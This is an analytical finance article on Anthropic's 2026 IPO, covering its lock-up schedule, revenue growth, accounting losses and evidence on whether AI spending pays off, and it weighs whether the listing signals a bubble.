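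Greenwood, Shleifer and You's *Bubbles for Fama* gives more direct evidence about booms in a single industry. In American data from 1926 to 2014, they found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had soared enough to meet their test, and 21 of these crashed within two years. Bigger booms were much more likely to crash. The chance was about 20% for an industry that had beaten the market by 50% over two years, about 50% for one that had beaten it by 100%, and about 80% at 150%. Getting out at the right time was still difficult, because in the booms that crashed, prices kept rising for an average of about five months after meeting the test and gained about 30% more before they fell.

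Greenwood and his coauthors counted share issuance among the warning signs, but they measured it by the percentage of companies in an industry that had recently sold a significant amount of stock. On that measure, SpaceX and Anthropic count as two companies, however large they are. The feeding frenzy Ruggie predicted, with dozens of smaller companies rushing to market, would therefore be a much worse sign than one record IPO. Lamont agreed, and his conditions for dropping the remaining doubt included a successful Anthropic IPO followed by a wave of smaller ones, perhaps five a week.

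### When Anthropic's shareholders may sell

The research on lock-ups is the most relevant to the draining argument. In *DotCom Mania* (2003), Eli Ofek and Matthew Richardson studied 400 internet companies. The companies' shares gained more than 1,000% between early 1998 and February 2000, then lost all of that gain by the end of 2000. Most of the companies had listed only a small part of their stock, and betting against them was expensive, so optimists set the price. From late 1999 into the spring of 2000, lock-ups ended at many of these companies at about the same time. Founders, employees and venture capitalists who were less optimistic than the public could then sell, and Ofek and Richardson argue that this helped burst the bubble.

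The timing fits, but other things also happened that spring. Paul Schultz found in 2008 that internet shares collapsed whether or not their own supply was increasing, which is hard to explain if lock-ups were the main cause. In ordinary times, the end of a lock-up has a modest effect. Laura Field and Gordon Hanka examined 1,948 lock-up expirations in *The Expiration of IPO Share Lockups* (2001) and found that prices fell by about 1.5% over three days, while trading volume rose by 40% and stayed higher. Even that small drop is puzzling, because everyone knows the date in advance and could sell before it.

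Most of the lock-ups in their study lasted about 180 days and ended all at once. Anthropic chose a long series of smaller releases, according to the final schedule, which MarketWatch took from the prospectus. While Anthropic was planning the IPO, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was considering unusually long lock-ups and letting existing shareholders sell some stock in the offering.

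| Date | Shares newly free to trade, up to | Total free to trade |
|---|---|---|
| IPO, including the banks' option | 1,127 million | 1,127 million |
| First day of trading | 315 million | 1,442 million |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | 1,745 million |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | 2,048 million |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | 2,401 million |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | 2,754 million |
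| Second full trading day after the 2026 results | about 1,700 million | about 4,450 million |

The 315 million shares released on the first day belonged to current and former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. More shares are released after each set of quarterly results until all of them can be sold. In all, the restrictions cover about 15.5 billion shares, including stock Anthropic has promised but not yet issued.

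By 2 February, the number of shares that can trade will be nearly two and a half times what Anthropic and its selling shareholders offered in the IPO. The release after the annual results is the largest on the list, worth about $141 billion at $83 a share, which is more than Anthropic could raise from the IPO and the private sale together. It comes two days after investors see a full year of accounts, so the results could attract buyers or drive them away just as more shareholders become free to sell.

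Releasing the shares in stages should prevent a single shock, and Anthropic's early investors may want to keep theirs, but buyers will still face new supply every few weeks through the winter. Inker said of SpaceX, which also releases its shares in stages, that such a schedule leaves the total unchanged and suggests that the company knows how much it is asking the market to absorb. The same could be said of Anthropic. If the extra supply pushes Anthropic's price down, the fall will not by itself show that the company was in a bubble.

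### Who would bear the losses

Scherer (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street*, objected to the listing ten days before it happened because early investors who sell pass their risk to somebody else. Matt Scherer had recently co-written a report on protecting the public from an AI crash. He accepted that a successful IPO might restore investors' confidence for a while. But he thought markets had been right to lose confidence in Anthropic and the rest of the industry. He argued that a successful IPO would fix none of their weaknesses and would leave ordinary people holding more of the risk when the crash came.

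The British writer Grace Blakeley made a sharper case in *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (2026), arguing that the company, its founders and its bankers were certain to be paid while everyone else carried the risk. Three days later, in *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (2026), she called the debut a textbook case of a bubble moving wealth upwards before it bursts.

The IPO fits this description only partly. Existing shareholders sold only about $2 billion of stock. The other $79 billion went to Anthropic to spend on the business, and the founders and early investors kept nearly all their shares. If the shares had become worthless the next day, these holders would have lost far more than the public. The transfer that Scherer and Blakeley fear depends on the lock-up schedule, which lets early shareholders sell their shares over the following year.

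Ruggie advised wealthy clients who had bought private stakes to recover their original investment when the companies listed, during a frenzy he expected to end badly. When a client sells, a member of the public or a fund investing on the public's behalf has to buy.

Many of those buyers will not have chosen to invest in Anthropic, because their pension or savings are in an index fund. Their direct exposure is small at first. Broad index funds usually weight a company by the shares that are free to trade, so a saver with $100,000 in the whole American market would have had about $120 in Anthropic at the IPO price. That would rise to about $1,400 once all of its existing shares are free to trade. Losing 90% of that would be unpleasant but not ruinous. The same saver has far more in Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet, whose shares would probably fall too if Anthropic could not pay its bills.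 Most of the danger to ordinary savers therefore existed before Anthropic listed, and stopping the IPO would not have removed it.

The case for listing is that it lets the public share in gains that used to stay private. American rules mostly restrict private companies' shares to people with an income above $200,000 or a net worth above $1 million, excluding their home. Private investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026, and almost nobody else could take part in that rise. Some tried to get in early through unregistered offerings, where the SEC warns that buyers could lose everything. A listed company also has to publish its accounts, and Scherer's criticism of Anthropic's finances relied on figures in the prospectus. Anyone who thinks a listed company's shares are overpriced can bet against them.

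This is a good argument for letting companies list early, but a weaker defense of a company that lists at more than $1 trillion, after private investors have already had a sixteenfold gain in fourteen months. Other proposals would give the public a share without making it pay that price. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders for a one-time 50% stock tax on large AI companies, alongside a national AI wealth fund. It also cites a report that Altman was discussing a 5% government stake in OpenAI with President Trump.

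Michael Burry, whom the film *The Big Short* made famous, wrote on X in late September that, for the good of humanity, the stock market should crash hard enough to stop both OpenAI and Anthropic from going public. 凤凰网's *迈克尔·伯里呼吁：股市应暴跌以阻止OpenAI和Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports his reason, that the two companies would absorb and destroy trillions of dollars of capital. He added that this was not even the worst harm they would do. If he is right about the waste, it matters less who owns the shares, because the capital will be lost whether or not the companies list.

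Burry also stood to gain from the crash he was hoping for. That week he had added to his bets against Nvidia, Oracle, Palantir, the memory-chip maker Micron and the Nasdaq 100 index. He expected to be proved right within a year, roughly the same period in which Ruggie expected a boom.

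## Was demand for Anthropic's models slowing?

When Griffin said that companies were scrutinizing their AI bills, investors already had a figure showing slower revenue growth at Anthropic, which seemed to support him. On 14 October 2026, Anthropic told prospective shareholders at a private meeting that its revenue from July to September was $16.8 billion. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reported that this was up 45% from $11.6 billion in the second quarter. Revenue had grown by more than 140% in the second quarter.

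Growth of 45% in three months was still fast, and most companies would be happy with that in a year. But buyers at the prices under discussion were paying for many years of rapid growth, so they wanted to know whether the rate would stabilize or keep falling.

### The quarterly figures

Press reports in October differed slightly on revenue for the first two quarters. Wheatley put first-quarter revenue at $4.8 billion, while 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic营收增速下滑，AI股遭抛售，市场重新审视增长与资本开支*, put it at $4.7 billion. 吕 gave both $11.5 billion and $11.6 billion for the second quarter, which made third-quarter growth about 46%. Anthropic resolved the discrepancies on 2 November, when it added third-quarter accounts to its prospectus. Rijo lists the exact amounts for the second quarter, the third quarter and the first half of the year, from which the first-quarter amount can be calculated.

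| Quarter of 2026 | Press reports in October | Amended prospectus | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7–4.8 billion | $4.731 billion | |
| Second | $11.5–11.6 billion | $11.555 billion | 144% |
| Third | $16.8 billion | $16.956 billion | 47% |

The differences between the reported quarterly figures have little bearing on whether demand was slowing. The two second-quarter figures are the same number, rounded differently. The final third-quarter figure is $156 million higher than the one Anthropic gave investors in mid-October, probably because the earlier figure was a preliminary total, given only two weeks after the quarter ended.

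Anthropic's revenue growth slowed in dollars as well as in percentage terms. The company added $6.8 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third. Growth rates usually fall as a company gets bigger, because the same increase in dollars is a smaller percentage of a larger total, but that explains only part of the slowdown.

### How a good quarter can hide a flat summer

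Henry Blodget, a well-known internet analyst during the dot-com boom who later co-founded Business Insider, thought Anthropic's growth was weaker than the quarterly figures suggested. In *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* (2026), he argued the day after the investor meeting that the company had barely grown between July and September.

His argument also used Anthropic's reported run-rate revenue of $65 billion for July, which is about $5.4 billion a month. Subtracting that from the quarter's $16.8 billion leaves $11.4 billion for August and September, an average of $5.7 billion a month. If revenue rose at a steady rate from July, it grew by only about 3% a month.

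The quarterly totals lead to a similar answer without the July figure. Suppose revenue grew at the same monthly rate throughout the first half of the year. Each quarter would then be larger than the one before by three months of growth, and since the second quarter was about 2.42 times the first, the monthly rate was the cube root of 2.42, which is 1.34, or growth of 34%. If *J* is June's revenue, then the second quarter was

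*J* + *J*/1.34 + *J*/1.34² = 2.30 × *J* = $11.6 billion

so June brought in about $5.04 billion. Three more months at June's level would have produced $15.1 billion, already 30% more than the second quarter, without any further growth at all. About two thirds of the third quarter's increase was therefore in place before the quarter began. To get from $15.1 billion to $16.8 billion, revenue had to grow by only 5.4% a month, to $5.3 billion in July, $5.6 billion in August and $5.9 billion in September. The final figures in the prospectus raise the result to 5.9%.

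This calculation depends on how revenue grew from month to month in the second quarter, which nobody outside Anthropic could see. Summer growth looks stronger if revenue jumped in April and then grew more slowly, because June revenue would have been lower, and weaker if growth sped up toward June.

| Assumed monthly growth, April to June | Revenue in June | Implied monthly growth, July to September |
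|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4.6 billion | 10% |
| 34% | $5.0 billion | 5% |
| 45% | $5.4 billion | 2% |

The sum also assumes smooth growth after June. A jump in July followed by two flat months would give the same total.

Blodget's version avoids the first problem but depends on how Anthropic calculates its run rate. He divided the $65 billion run rate by 12. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run*, explains that Anthropic multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds monthly subscription fees multiplied by 12. If nearly all of the $65 billion came from usage, revenue for the 31 days of July was about $5.5 billion, which would leave even less room for growth in August and September.

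Blodget also noticed that Anthropic had not given investors a run rate for September, and suspected, correctly, that the figure was unimpressive. Ehsan calculated from figures Anthropic published on 10 November that the run rate was about $71 billion at the end of September. That was 9% above July's, or growth of roughly 4.5% a month. At that pace the run rate would still grow about 70% in a year, but in the spring it had been growing 34% a month.

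### The rebound in October

The same filing made Blodget's conclusion look premature, because the run rate had reached about $81 billion by 31 October. 钛媒体's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026) also reports that the rate had risen by $10 billion, or about 14%, since the end of September. Mowshowitz had written on 28 October that growth would probably pick up in the fourth quarter.

One month's run rate is limited evidence, because it uses a 28-day window and a few good weeks can raise it quickly. Anthropic warned that holidays can also move it. The run rate may include payments from customers Anthropic later finds to have broken its usage rules, and no outside firm has verified it. Anthropic told investors to expect run-rate growth to slow, possibly sharply.

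Still, the October figure gives some idea of fourth-quarter revenue. If revenue stayed at the October level, the quarter would bring in a little over $20 billion, about 19% more than the third. If it kept growing by 14% a month, the total would be about $23 billion, an increase of 37%. So the quarterly growth rate would fall again even if October's recovery continued, because the flat summer months would lower the starting point. An investor could check whether the recovery lasted by looking at the December run rate. People familiar with Anthropic's plans had told Reuters to expect $100 billion by the end of the year, and reaching that from $81 billion would take growth of about 11% a month.

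### OpenAI's missing $20 billion

Investors were already nervous when they saw Anthropic's third-quarter figure, because of news about OpenAI six days earlier. OpenAI had indicated at one investor event that its run-rate revenue for September was approaching $70 billion, but then told investors that it was almost $50 billion. When the news broke on 8 October, the Nasdaq fell by 1.25%, and shares in suppliers such as Oracle, CoreWeave and Nvidia fell by more.

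Wheatley blamed a miscalculation. A Reuters report published by KSL, *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, gave a more specific explanation from a person familiar with the matter, who said most of the gap came from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic. The two companies count sales through cloud providers differently. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Anthropic counts the whole payment as revenue and treats Amazon's share as a cost. Such shares average about 16% across Anthropic's cloud partners. OpenAI leaves sales through partners such as Amazon and Google out of its figure. The higher number was apparently an estimate of OpenAI's revenue using a method closer to Anthropic's.

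Whether Anthropic or OpenAI looks bigger can depend on how sales through cloud providers are counted. Anthropic's September run rate was $71 billion, and nearly half of that came from such sales. Excluding them would have reduced the figure to under $40 billion, well below OpenAI's $50 billion. Subtracting only the providers' 16% share of those sales would have reduced it to about $65 billion.

OpenAI's apparent loss of $20 billion in October therefore came from investors comparing unlike figures, not from lost business. But growth then stalled. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), the run rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, and OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections. Two months without growth was a sharp change for a company that had started the year at $20 billion.

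### Why Anthropic's growth stalled

The first explanation for Anthropic's poor summer is that rivals had better models, and OpenAI's figures help to test it. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had gone through a difficult period. People disliked several versions of Opus, one of its model lines, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Fable, a more powerful Anthropic model, had problems over customer data retention.

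OpenAI's revenue grew faster than Anthropic's over the summer, as it would have if customers were switching to OpenAI. OpenAI took in $6.7 billion in the second quarter, a yearly pace of about $27 billion, and had almost doubled that pace by September. Anthropic's pace rose by about half over the same period. In October, OpenAI's revenue was flat while Anthropic's grew quickly. This pattern suggests that the two companies were competing for the same customers, though OpenAI also sells to hundreds of millions of consumers, and its growth may have come from them. In either case, the summer figures make a general collapse in demand for AI unlikely.

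Customers may also have reached the limit of what they would spend. Landymore (2026), in *Economists Are Hyperventilating Over the AI Bubble*, describes companies that capped their AI budgets after unpleasant surprises. One reportedly spent $500 million on Claude in a single month, which would be nearly a tenth of what Anthropic earned in a typical month that summer. The quickest way for such a customer to save money is to send routine work to a cheaper model. Landymore and Blodget both report that companies were using Chinese models for some tasks. Griffin described the same behavior, which can hurt Anthropic even if the customer uses more AI than before.

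Cheaper competitors can also reduce revenue by forcing Anthropic to lower its prices. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, found evidence of this in the amended prospectus. Price cuts on new models and discounts in contracts took about $600 million off revenue growth between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise the third quarter's growth from 47% to 52%. Even that difference overstates the effect, because lower prices encourage customers to use more. Price cuts therefore explain very little of the fall in growth from 144%.

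A less worrying explanation is that office workers were on holiday and not sending requests to Claude. Blodget accepted that August is usually slow, but thought it was early in the product's life for such a strong seasonal effect, and expected September to make up the shortfall. The jump in October fits this explanation better than September does. There is little history to check it against, since Anthropic's revenue in the summer of 2025 was less than a tenth as large and growing too fast for a seasonal dip to show.

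Finally, Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to meet demand. Blodget called this a "high-quality problem", because sales would recover as soon as new capacity arrived. Anthropic's spending supports this explanation. In the third quarter it bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term contracts, at prices well above those in its long-term contracts, which reduced its profit margin. It would have had no reason to do this if it had idle machines. But Anthropic also uses computing power to train new models, and it did not say how much of the expensive capacity went to customers.

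October's rebound is evidence against the most pessimistic explanation, that customer demand had reached a permanent limit. It does not show which of the other explanations is right, because a new school year, new capacity and a stronger position relative to OpenAI would all have raised revenue in the same month. Several of them probably contributed.

### What companies get for their money

Spending can rebound even if it isn't worthwhile. If Griffin was right that companies get uneven value from AI, those that get less will eventually cut back. Researchers have tested his claim by asking managers and by measuring work.

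The most quoted survey result, that 95% of organizations were getting no return from generative AI, is also one of the weakest. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), by Aditya Challapally and colleagues at MIT's Project NANDA, based it on a review of about 300 publicly disclosed projects, interviews with people at 52 organizations and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at industry conferences. The sample is small, and people who attend conferences are not typical. The researchers also counted a project as successful only if it had a marked effect on profit or productivity soon after the pilot stage, so a project that saved some time but had no visible effect on the accounts would fail.

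The accounting firm PwC surveyed 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries and territories for its *29th Global CEO Survey*, published in January 2026. About 12% said that AI had both raised revenue and cut costs over the previous twelve months, while 56% said it had done neither. Ivan Yotzov and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in America, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). Around 70% of the firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

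Other managers are much happier. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a Wharton School survey of about 800 decision-makers at large American companies, found that roughly three quarters reported a positive return on generative AI. Some of the difference may come from who answered, since people who chose a product tend to think well of it. But both results can also be correct. A company that spends $1 million on AI and saves $1.5 million has earned a 50% return, but if its revenue is $5 billion, the chief executive is unlikely to notice the gain.

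Studies that measure work directly don't rely on people's opinions, though each covers a narrow group. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and compared those who had it with those still waiting. The assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15% on average. Although the agents did the same job at the same company, the less experienced ones gained about twice the average and the best gained almost nothing.

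Programming matters more to Anthropic, because coding tools have driven much of its growth. In 2025 Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, an AI research group, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source programmers, who mostly used Anthropic's models. The researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each of 246 tasks. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. The result casts some doubt on surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

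The first study's result was also soon out of date. In a larger follow-up that METR reported in February 2026, tasks with AI took an estimated 18% less time among programmers from the first study and 4% less among new recruits. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. METR thought both were probably too low, because many programmers now refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, or left out the tasks for which they most wanted it.

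Time saved on a task doesn't always benefit the employer. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Users of AI chatbots reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, and the records showed no significant effect on earnings or hours worked. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI systems could carry out long tasks by themselves.

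Whether a productivity gain is worth paying for depends on the price. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $200,000 a year and uses $20,000 of Claude. Claude has to save at least 10% of the programmer's time to pay for itself. At 18% it saves $36,000 of work and is a bargain, while at 4% it saves only $8,000 and the employer would do better to find a cheaper model. One of METR's two estimates is above 10% and the other is below it, so the same tool at the same price could be good value for one team and a waste for another.

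The research supports Griffin's use of the word "uneven", at least up to early 2026. It is less useful for predicting Anthropic's sales, because most of the evidence comes from older models and customers have since spent far more. The number of customers paying Anthropic at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the twelve months to September. Rijo also cites net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, so existing customers had increased their spending roughly ninefold. Some of that spending was surely experiment or waste, but it is difficult to believe that so many businesses would spend so much more if they were getting nothing back.

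Surveys also count every company equally, but about 250 customers each paid Anthropic more than $10 million in a year, and the top five supplied about a quarter of its revenue. Losing thousands of disappointed small firms might barely affect that revenue, but it would drop immediately if two or three of the largest customers decided that a cheaper model was good enough.

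## Did the losses in Anthropic's prospectus show a bubble?

Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Nolan ranked it among the largest half-year losses any company has recorded. Most of the loss came from a rise in the value of Anthropic's own shares, and the business itself came close to breaking even, although critics of Anthropic's valuation pointed to losses of this size.

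### Who argued from the losses

This argument predates the prospectus. In August, when investors were discussing a $2 trillion valuation, Fortune (2026) called it awkward that Anthropic wasn't making money yet. The average company in the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, was trading at about 34 times its past year's profit and 25 times its expected profit. At those multiples, a $2 trillion company would need to earn between $59 billion and $79 billion a year.

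A draft prospectus that leaked in late September included figures from Anthropic's accounts. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, reported on 29 September that the company had lost $42 billion in 2025, and *Fortune* covered the leak the same day. Dina also reported that $34 billion of the loss was an accounting charge, so readers had reason not to take the total at face value. That week, Michael Burry predicted a crash based on the capital he expected AI companies to destroy in future. Reuters reported the half-year loss on 21 October in *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion* (2026), which drew on a later draft of the prospectus.

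Anyone writing after 26 October could read the public filing. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, acknowledged the accounting charge but wrote that the company was "losing money nonetheless". She called the IPO, which would test the AI bubble, "a trillion-dollar leap of faith", partly because Anthropic admitted limited experience in so many areas. She also thought competition could turn AI into a commodity. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, called $1.3 trillion a staggering sum for a company "nowhere near profitable". He cited the $42 billion loss without mentioning that four fifths of it was an accounting charge. Scherer and Blakeley, who feared the public would bear the cost of a crash, also wrote after the filing.

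Neither Garfinkle nor Tangermann claimed that the losses proved there was a bubble, but Tangermann wrote that Anthropic's expenses still vastly outweighed its revenue. That was true of 2025, when the company spent $2.76 for every dollar of revenue, but by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending $1.03.

### What the net losses consist of

A net loss combines the operating profit or loss, which comes from running the business, with everything else, such as interest, tax and changes in the value of financial contracts. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, less than 1% of its net loss. Almazora gives the operating loss for 2025, and AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives a revaluation charge of $94 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Subtracting the first half's charge from AP's figure gives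 an estimate of the third quarter's charge.

| Period | Net loss | Revaluation charge | Operating loss | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $42 billion | $34 billion | $8.1 billion | about $0 |
| First half of 2026 | $80.7 billion | $72.4 billion | $0.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $23.3 billion | about $21.6 billion | $0.6 billion | about $1.1 billion |

The net loss for the first half of 2026 was nearly twice the loss for all of 2025, but the operating loss was less than a tenth as large. An investor who looked only at the net loss would have thought the business was getting worse when it was improving quickly.

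Nolan and the data company PitchBook both discussed the $72.4 billion but not the remaining $7.7 billion, which is harder to explain. By definition, the remainder did not come from running the business, so it must be some mixture of financing costs, investment results and tax. A steady expense would probably have been several billion dollars again in the third quarter, but the remainder was only about $1.1 billion. A one-off financing cost is therefore more likely, perhaps connected with the large fundraising in the spring.

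### How a rising share price creates a loss

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion by issuing convertible notes, which the lenders may exchange for shares at $20 each, or 500 million shares in total. If the share price rises to $50, those shares are worth $25 billion, so the notes are worth at least that much. A company that carries its notes at their current value must then show a debt of at least $25 billion instead of $10 billion. It books the increase of at least $15 billion as a loss, though it has paid out no cash.

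If the price then falls to $30, the notes are worth $15 billion and the company books a profit of $10 billion. The more enthusiastic investors are, the worse the accounts look. Once the lenders take their shares, the debt disappears and the charges stop.

The $15 billion is a real cost to the company's earlier shareholders. At $50 a share, the company could have raised $10 billion by selling 200 million shares, but it has to give the lenders 500 million. The extra 300 million shares are worth $15 billion, the same as the loss in the accounts, and issuing them leaves the earlier shareholders with a smaller part of the company. Somebody who buys at the IPO doesn't pay this cost again, as long as the valuation they use already counts the lenders' shares.

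Some of Anthropic's lenders were also its suppliers. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon put $8.0 billion into convertible notes between 2023 and 2025. These were converting into preferred stock, which usually ranks ahead of ordinary shares if a company fails. The rise in value that Anthropic booked as a loss was a gain for Amazon and the other lenders.

Most of Anthropic's notes seem to have stopped being debt by the autumn. Sirois (2026), in *Everyone Sees Anthropic's $104B Loss*, points out that shareholders' equity (what the company owns minus what it owes) rose from minus $127.6 billion at the end of June to $7.6 billion at the end of September. Anthropic lost $23.3 billion in those three months, so something else must have added about $158 billion. That is more than it had ever raised from investors, and the most likely explanation is that notes and similar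 contracts became shares. That would fit Mowshowitz's view that the notes were "already de facto converted". If he is right, the revaluation charge should be small or absent in later accounts.

The charge is circular evidence of a bubble. It reflects an enormous increase in investors' valuation of Anthropic, which was already known from the funding rounds, and it would be the same whether or not that increase was justified.

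### The result of running the business

The operating figures are a better guide. The table below combines the quarterly figures from both versions of the prospectus. The first quarter's operating loss is calculated from the half-year total.

| Quarter of 2026 | Operating profit or loss | Adjusted operating profit or loss | Adjusted margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −$1.7 billion | −$0.6 billion | −13% |
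| Second | +$1.0 billion | +$2.2 billion | 19% |
| Third | −$0.6 billion | +$2.5 billion | 15% |

The adjusted margin is adjusted operating profit as a percentage of revenue. It was much more negative in every quarter before 2026. In the first half of 2026, adjusted operating profit was $1.6 billion, or about 10% of revenue.

According to Rijo, Anthropic attributed its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of short-term computing power and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing cost is harder to exclude because the company needed that capacity during the quarter, although Deutscher (2026), in *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*, makes it sound exceptional by calling it a charge. Anthropic expects to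 replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity.

Anthropic also kept little of its new revenue as profit in the third quarter. Between the first and second quarters, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and adjusted profit by $2.8 billion, or about 41 cents for each additional dollar of revenue. Between the second and third, revenue rose by $5.4 billion and adjusted profit by only $0.3 billion, or about 6 cents. This drop matters more to the valuation than the $80.7 billion, because the price depended on the expectation that Anthropic would become much more profitable as it grew.

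The cash flow figures are more encouraging. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half and another $2.6 billion in the third quarter. In the first half of the previous year, they had used $1.5 billion. A company can have an operating loss and still take in cash because some of its costs, such as pay in shares, require no cash. Customers may also pay in advance and suppliers may wait for their money, though these timing differences can reverse.

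Some of Anthropic's operating cash flow may have been interest rather than money from customers. American accounting rules normally count interest received as cash from operations, and Anthropic held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. At an illustrative interest rate of 4%, that would earn about $1.3 billion a quarter, half of the third quarter's operating cash flow. Cash from operations also excludes spending on buildings and equipment, and Anthropic was planning its own data centers.

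Still, by Mowshowitz's figures, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and used only about $10 billion of it since 2021. Its accounts showed accumulated losses of $156.2 billion over the same period.

### What adjusted profit leaves out

Adjusted operating profit excludes pay in shares, which is a large cost at Anthropic. In the third quarter, the company had an adjusted profit of $2.5 billion and an operating loss of $0.6 billion, a gap of about $3.1 billion. The donation charge accounts for $2.0 billion of this. That leaves roughly $1.1 billion for pay in shares, or about $200,000 for each of its 5,300 employees.

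Companies exclude this pay because it uses no cash, but shareholders bear the cost. Suppose a company has revenue of $100, pays $80 in cash costs and gives its staff $25 in new shares. Its adjusted profit is $20. If it had sold those shares to the public for $25 and paid its staff with the money, its owners would be in the same position, but it would have to report a loss of $5. The American investor Warren Buffett has complained about this practice for decades, arguing that pay is an expense whatever form it takes.

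The defense of the adjusted figure is that it helps investors judge whether a company can pay its bills. A business with an adjusted profit can usually cover its daily costs without raising money, which would matter to a lender. Shareholders also have to consider dilution. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares after the IPO would own only 0.74% if the total rose to the fully diluted 18 billion, though employees would not receive all of the new shares.

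Even the ordinary operating figure may understate the cost. Companies normally record pay in shares at the price on the day they promise it and do not update the amount when the price rises. Shares promised to an employee in early 2025 had multiplied in value by the time of the IPO, but the expense would still reflect the old price. The accounting for convertible notes does reflect later price rises, so Anthropic's accounts contain a huge charge for the shares it owed to lenders and a modest one for those it owed to staff.

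Start-ups often promise employees shares that they receive only if the company is sold or goes public, so the accounts may show no cost until the IPO, when several years' pay appears at once. Snap, the maker of Snapchat, recorded about $2 billion of pay in shares in the quarter of its 2017 IPO, which made up most of its loss for that quarter. If Anthropic made similar promises, its results for the fourth quarter of 2026 will include a large charge that its adjusted profit leaves out.

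### Was Anthropic profitable?

On 28 October Mowshowitz wrote that "Anthropic is profitable". He cited the $3.9 billion of cash from operations and correctly dismissed the $80 billion loss as a revaluation. But by the usual measure, operating profit, Anthropic had made money in only one of the two quarters he was discussing and had lost money over the two combined. Five days later, the amended filing showed another operating loss.

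Anthropic did not claim to be profitable without adjustments. Its prospectus told investors to expect that "our losses will continue" as it spent on growth. Such warnings should be taken somewhat less seriously than other statements, because companies list every risk they can think of in the risk section in case shareholders sue over one they left out. But this one was probably more than a formality, because the third quarter had ended almost four weeks before the filing and Anthropic had already given prospective investors preliminary results for it.

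"Nowhere near profitable" is no more accurate. The operating loss was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, or about 3%, and a modest price rise or a smaller donation program could have eliminated it. The fairest description is that the business was roughly breaking even, with a profit if pay in shares is excluded and a small loss if it is included.

Anthropic's supporters can argue that break-even understates how good the business is, because much of the spending goes on developing future models. Gross profit (revenue minus the direct cost of providing the service) was $7.1 billion in the third quarter, or 42 cents of each dollar of revenue. Research, marketing and other costs came to 45 cents. On this view, Anthropic could become very profitable whenever it chose to spend less on research.

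Anthropic's models go out of date quickly. EconoTimes' *PitchBook says accounting drives Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss* (2026) reports that models less than six months old generated 80% of third-quarter revenue. If Anthropic stopped developing new models, it would probably have a few excellent quarters and then lose customers to its rivals. Most of its research spending therefore goes to maintaining its business rather than expanding it. That spending could still fall as a share of revenue if revenue grows faster, which is how the business improved so much in the first half of 2026.

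### What a loss can show about a price

A company that loses money can still be cheap if its later profits are large enough. Amazon did not make a full-year profit until 2003, yet investors who bought at its IPO did extremely well. Being profitable also doesn't prevent a company from being far too expensive. Cisco earned more than $2 billion in its 2000 financial year, but its shares peaked at roughly 200 times its yearly profit.

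Losses among newly listed companies are only slightly more useful for judging whether the market as a whole is in a bubble. Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who keeps records on American IPOs, found that about four fifths of the companies that listed in 2000 were losing money. The proportion was about the same in 2018, but no crash comparable to the dot-com crash followed.

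The better argument from the accounts is the one *Fortune* made in August, that Anthropic's profits were small relative to its price. At 25 times expected profit, a valuation of $1.5 trillion requires about $60 billion of profit in the coming year. Anthropic's adjusted profit in the third quarter was equivalent to about $10 billion a year. Sirois, who owns the shares and was still buying in December, reports that analysts expected revenue of about $130 billion in 2027. To earn $60 billion from that, Anthropic would have to keep 46 cents of every dollar after all costs, including tax and employees' pay in shares.

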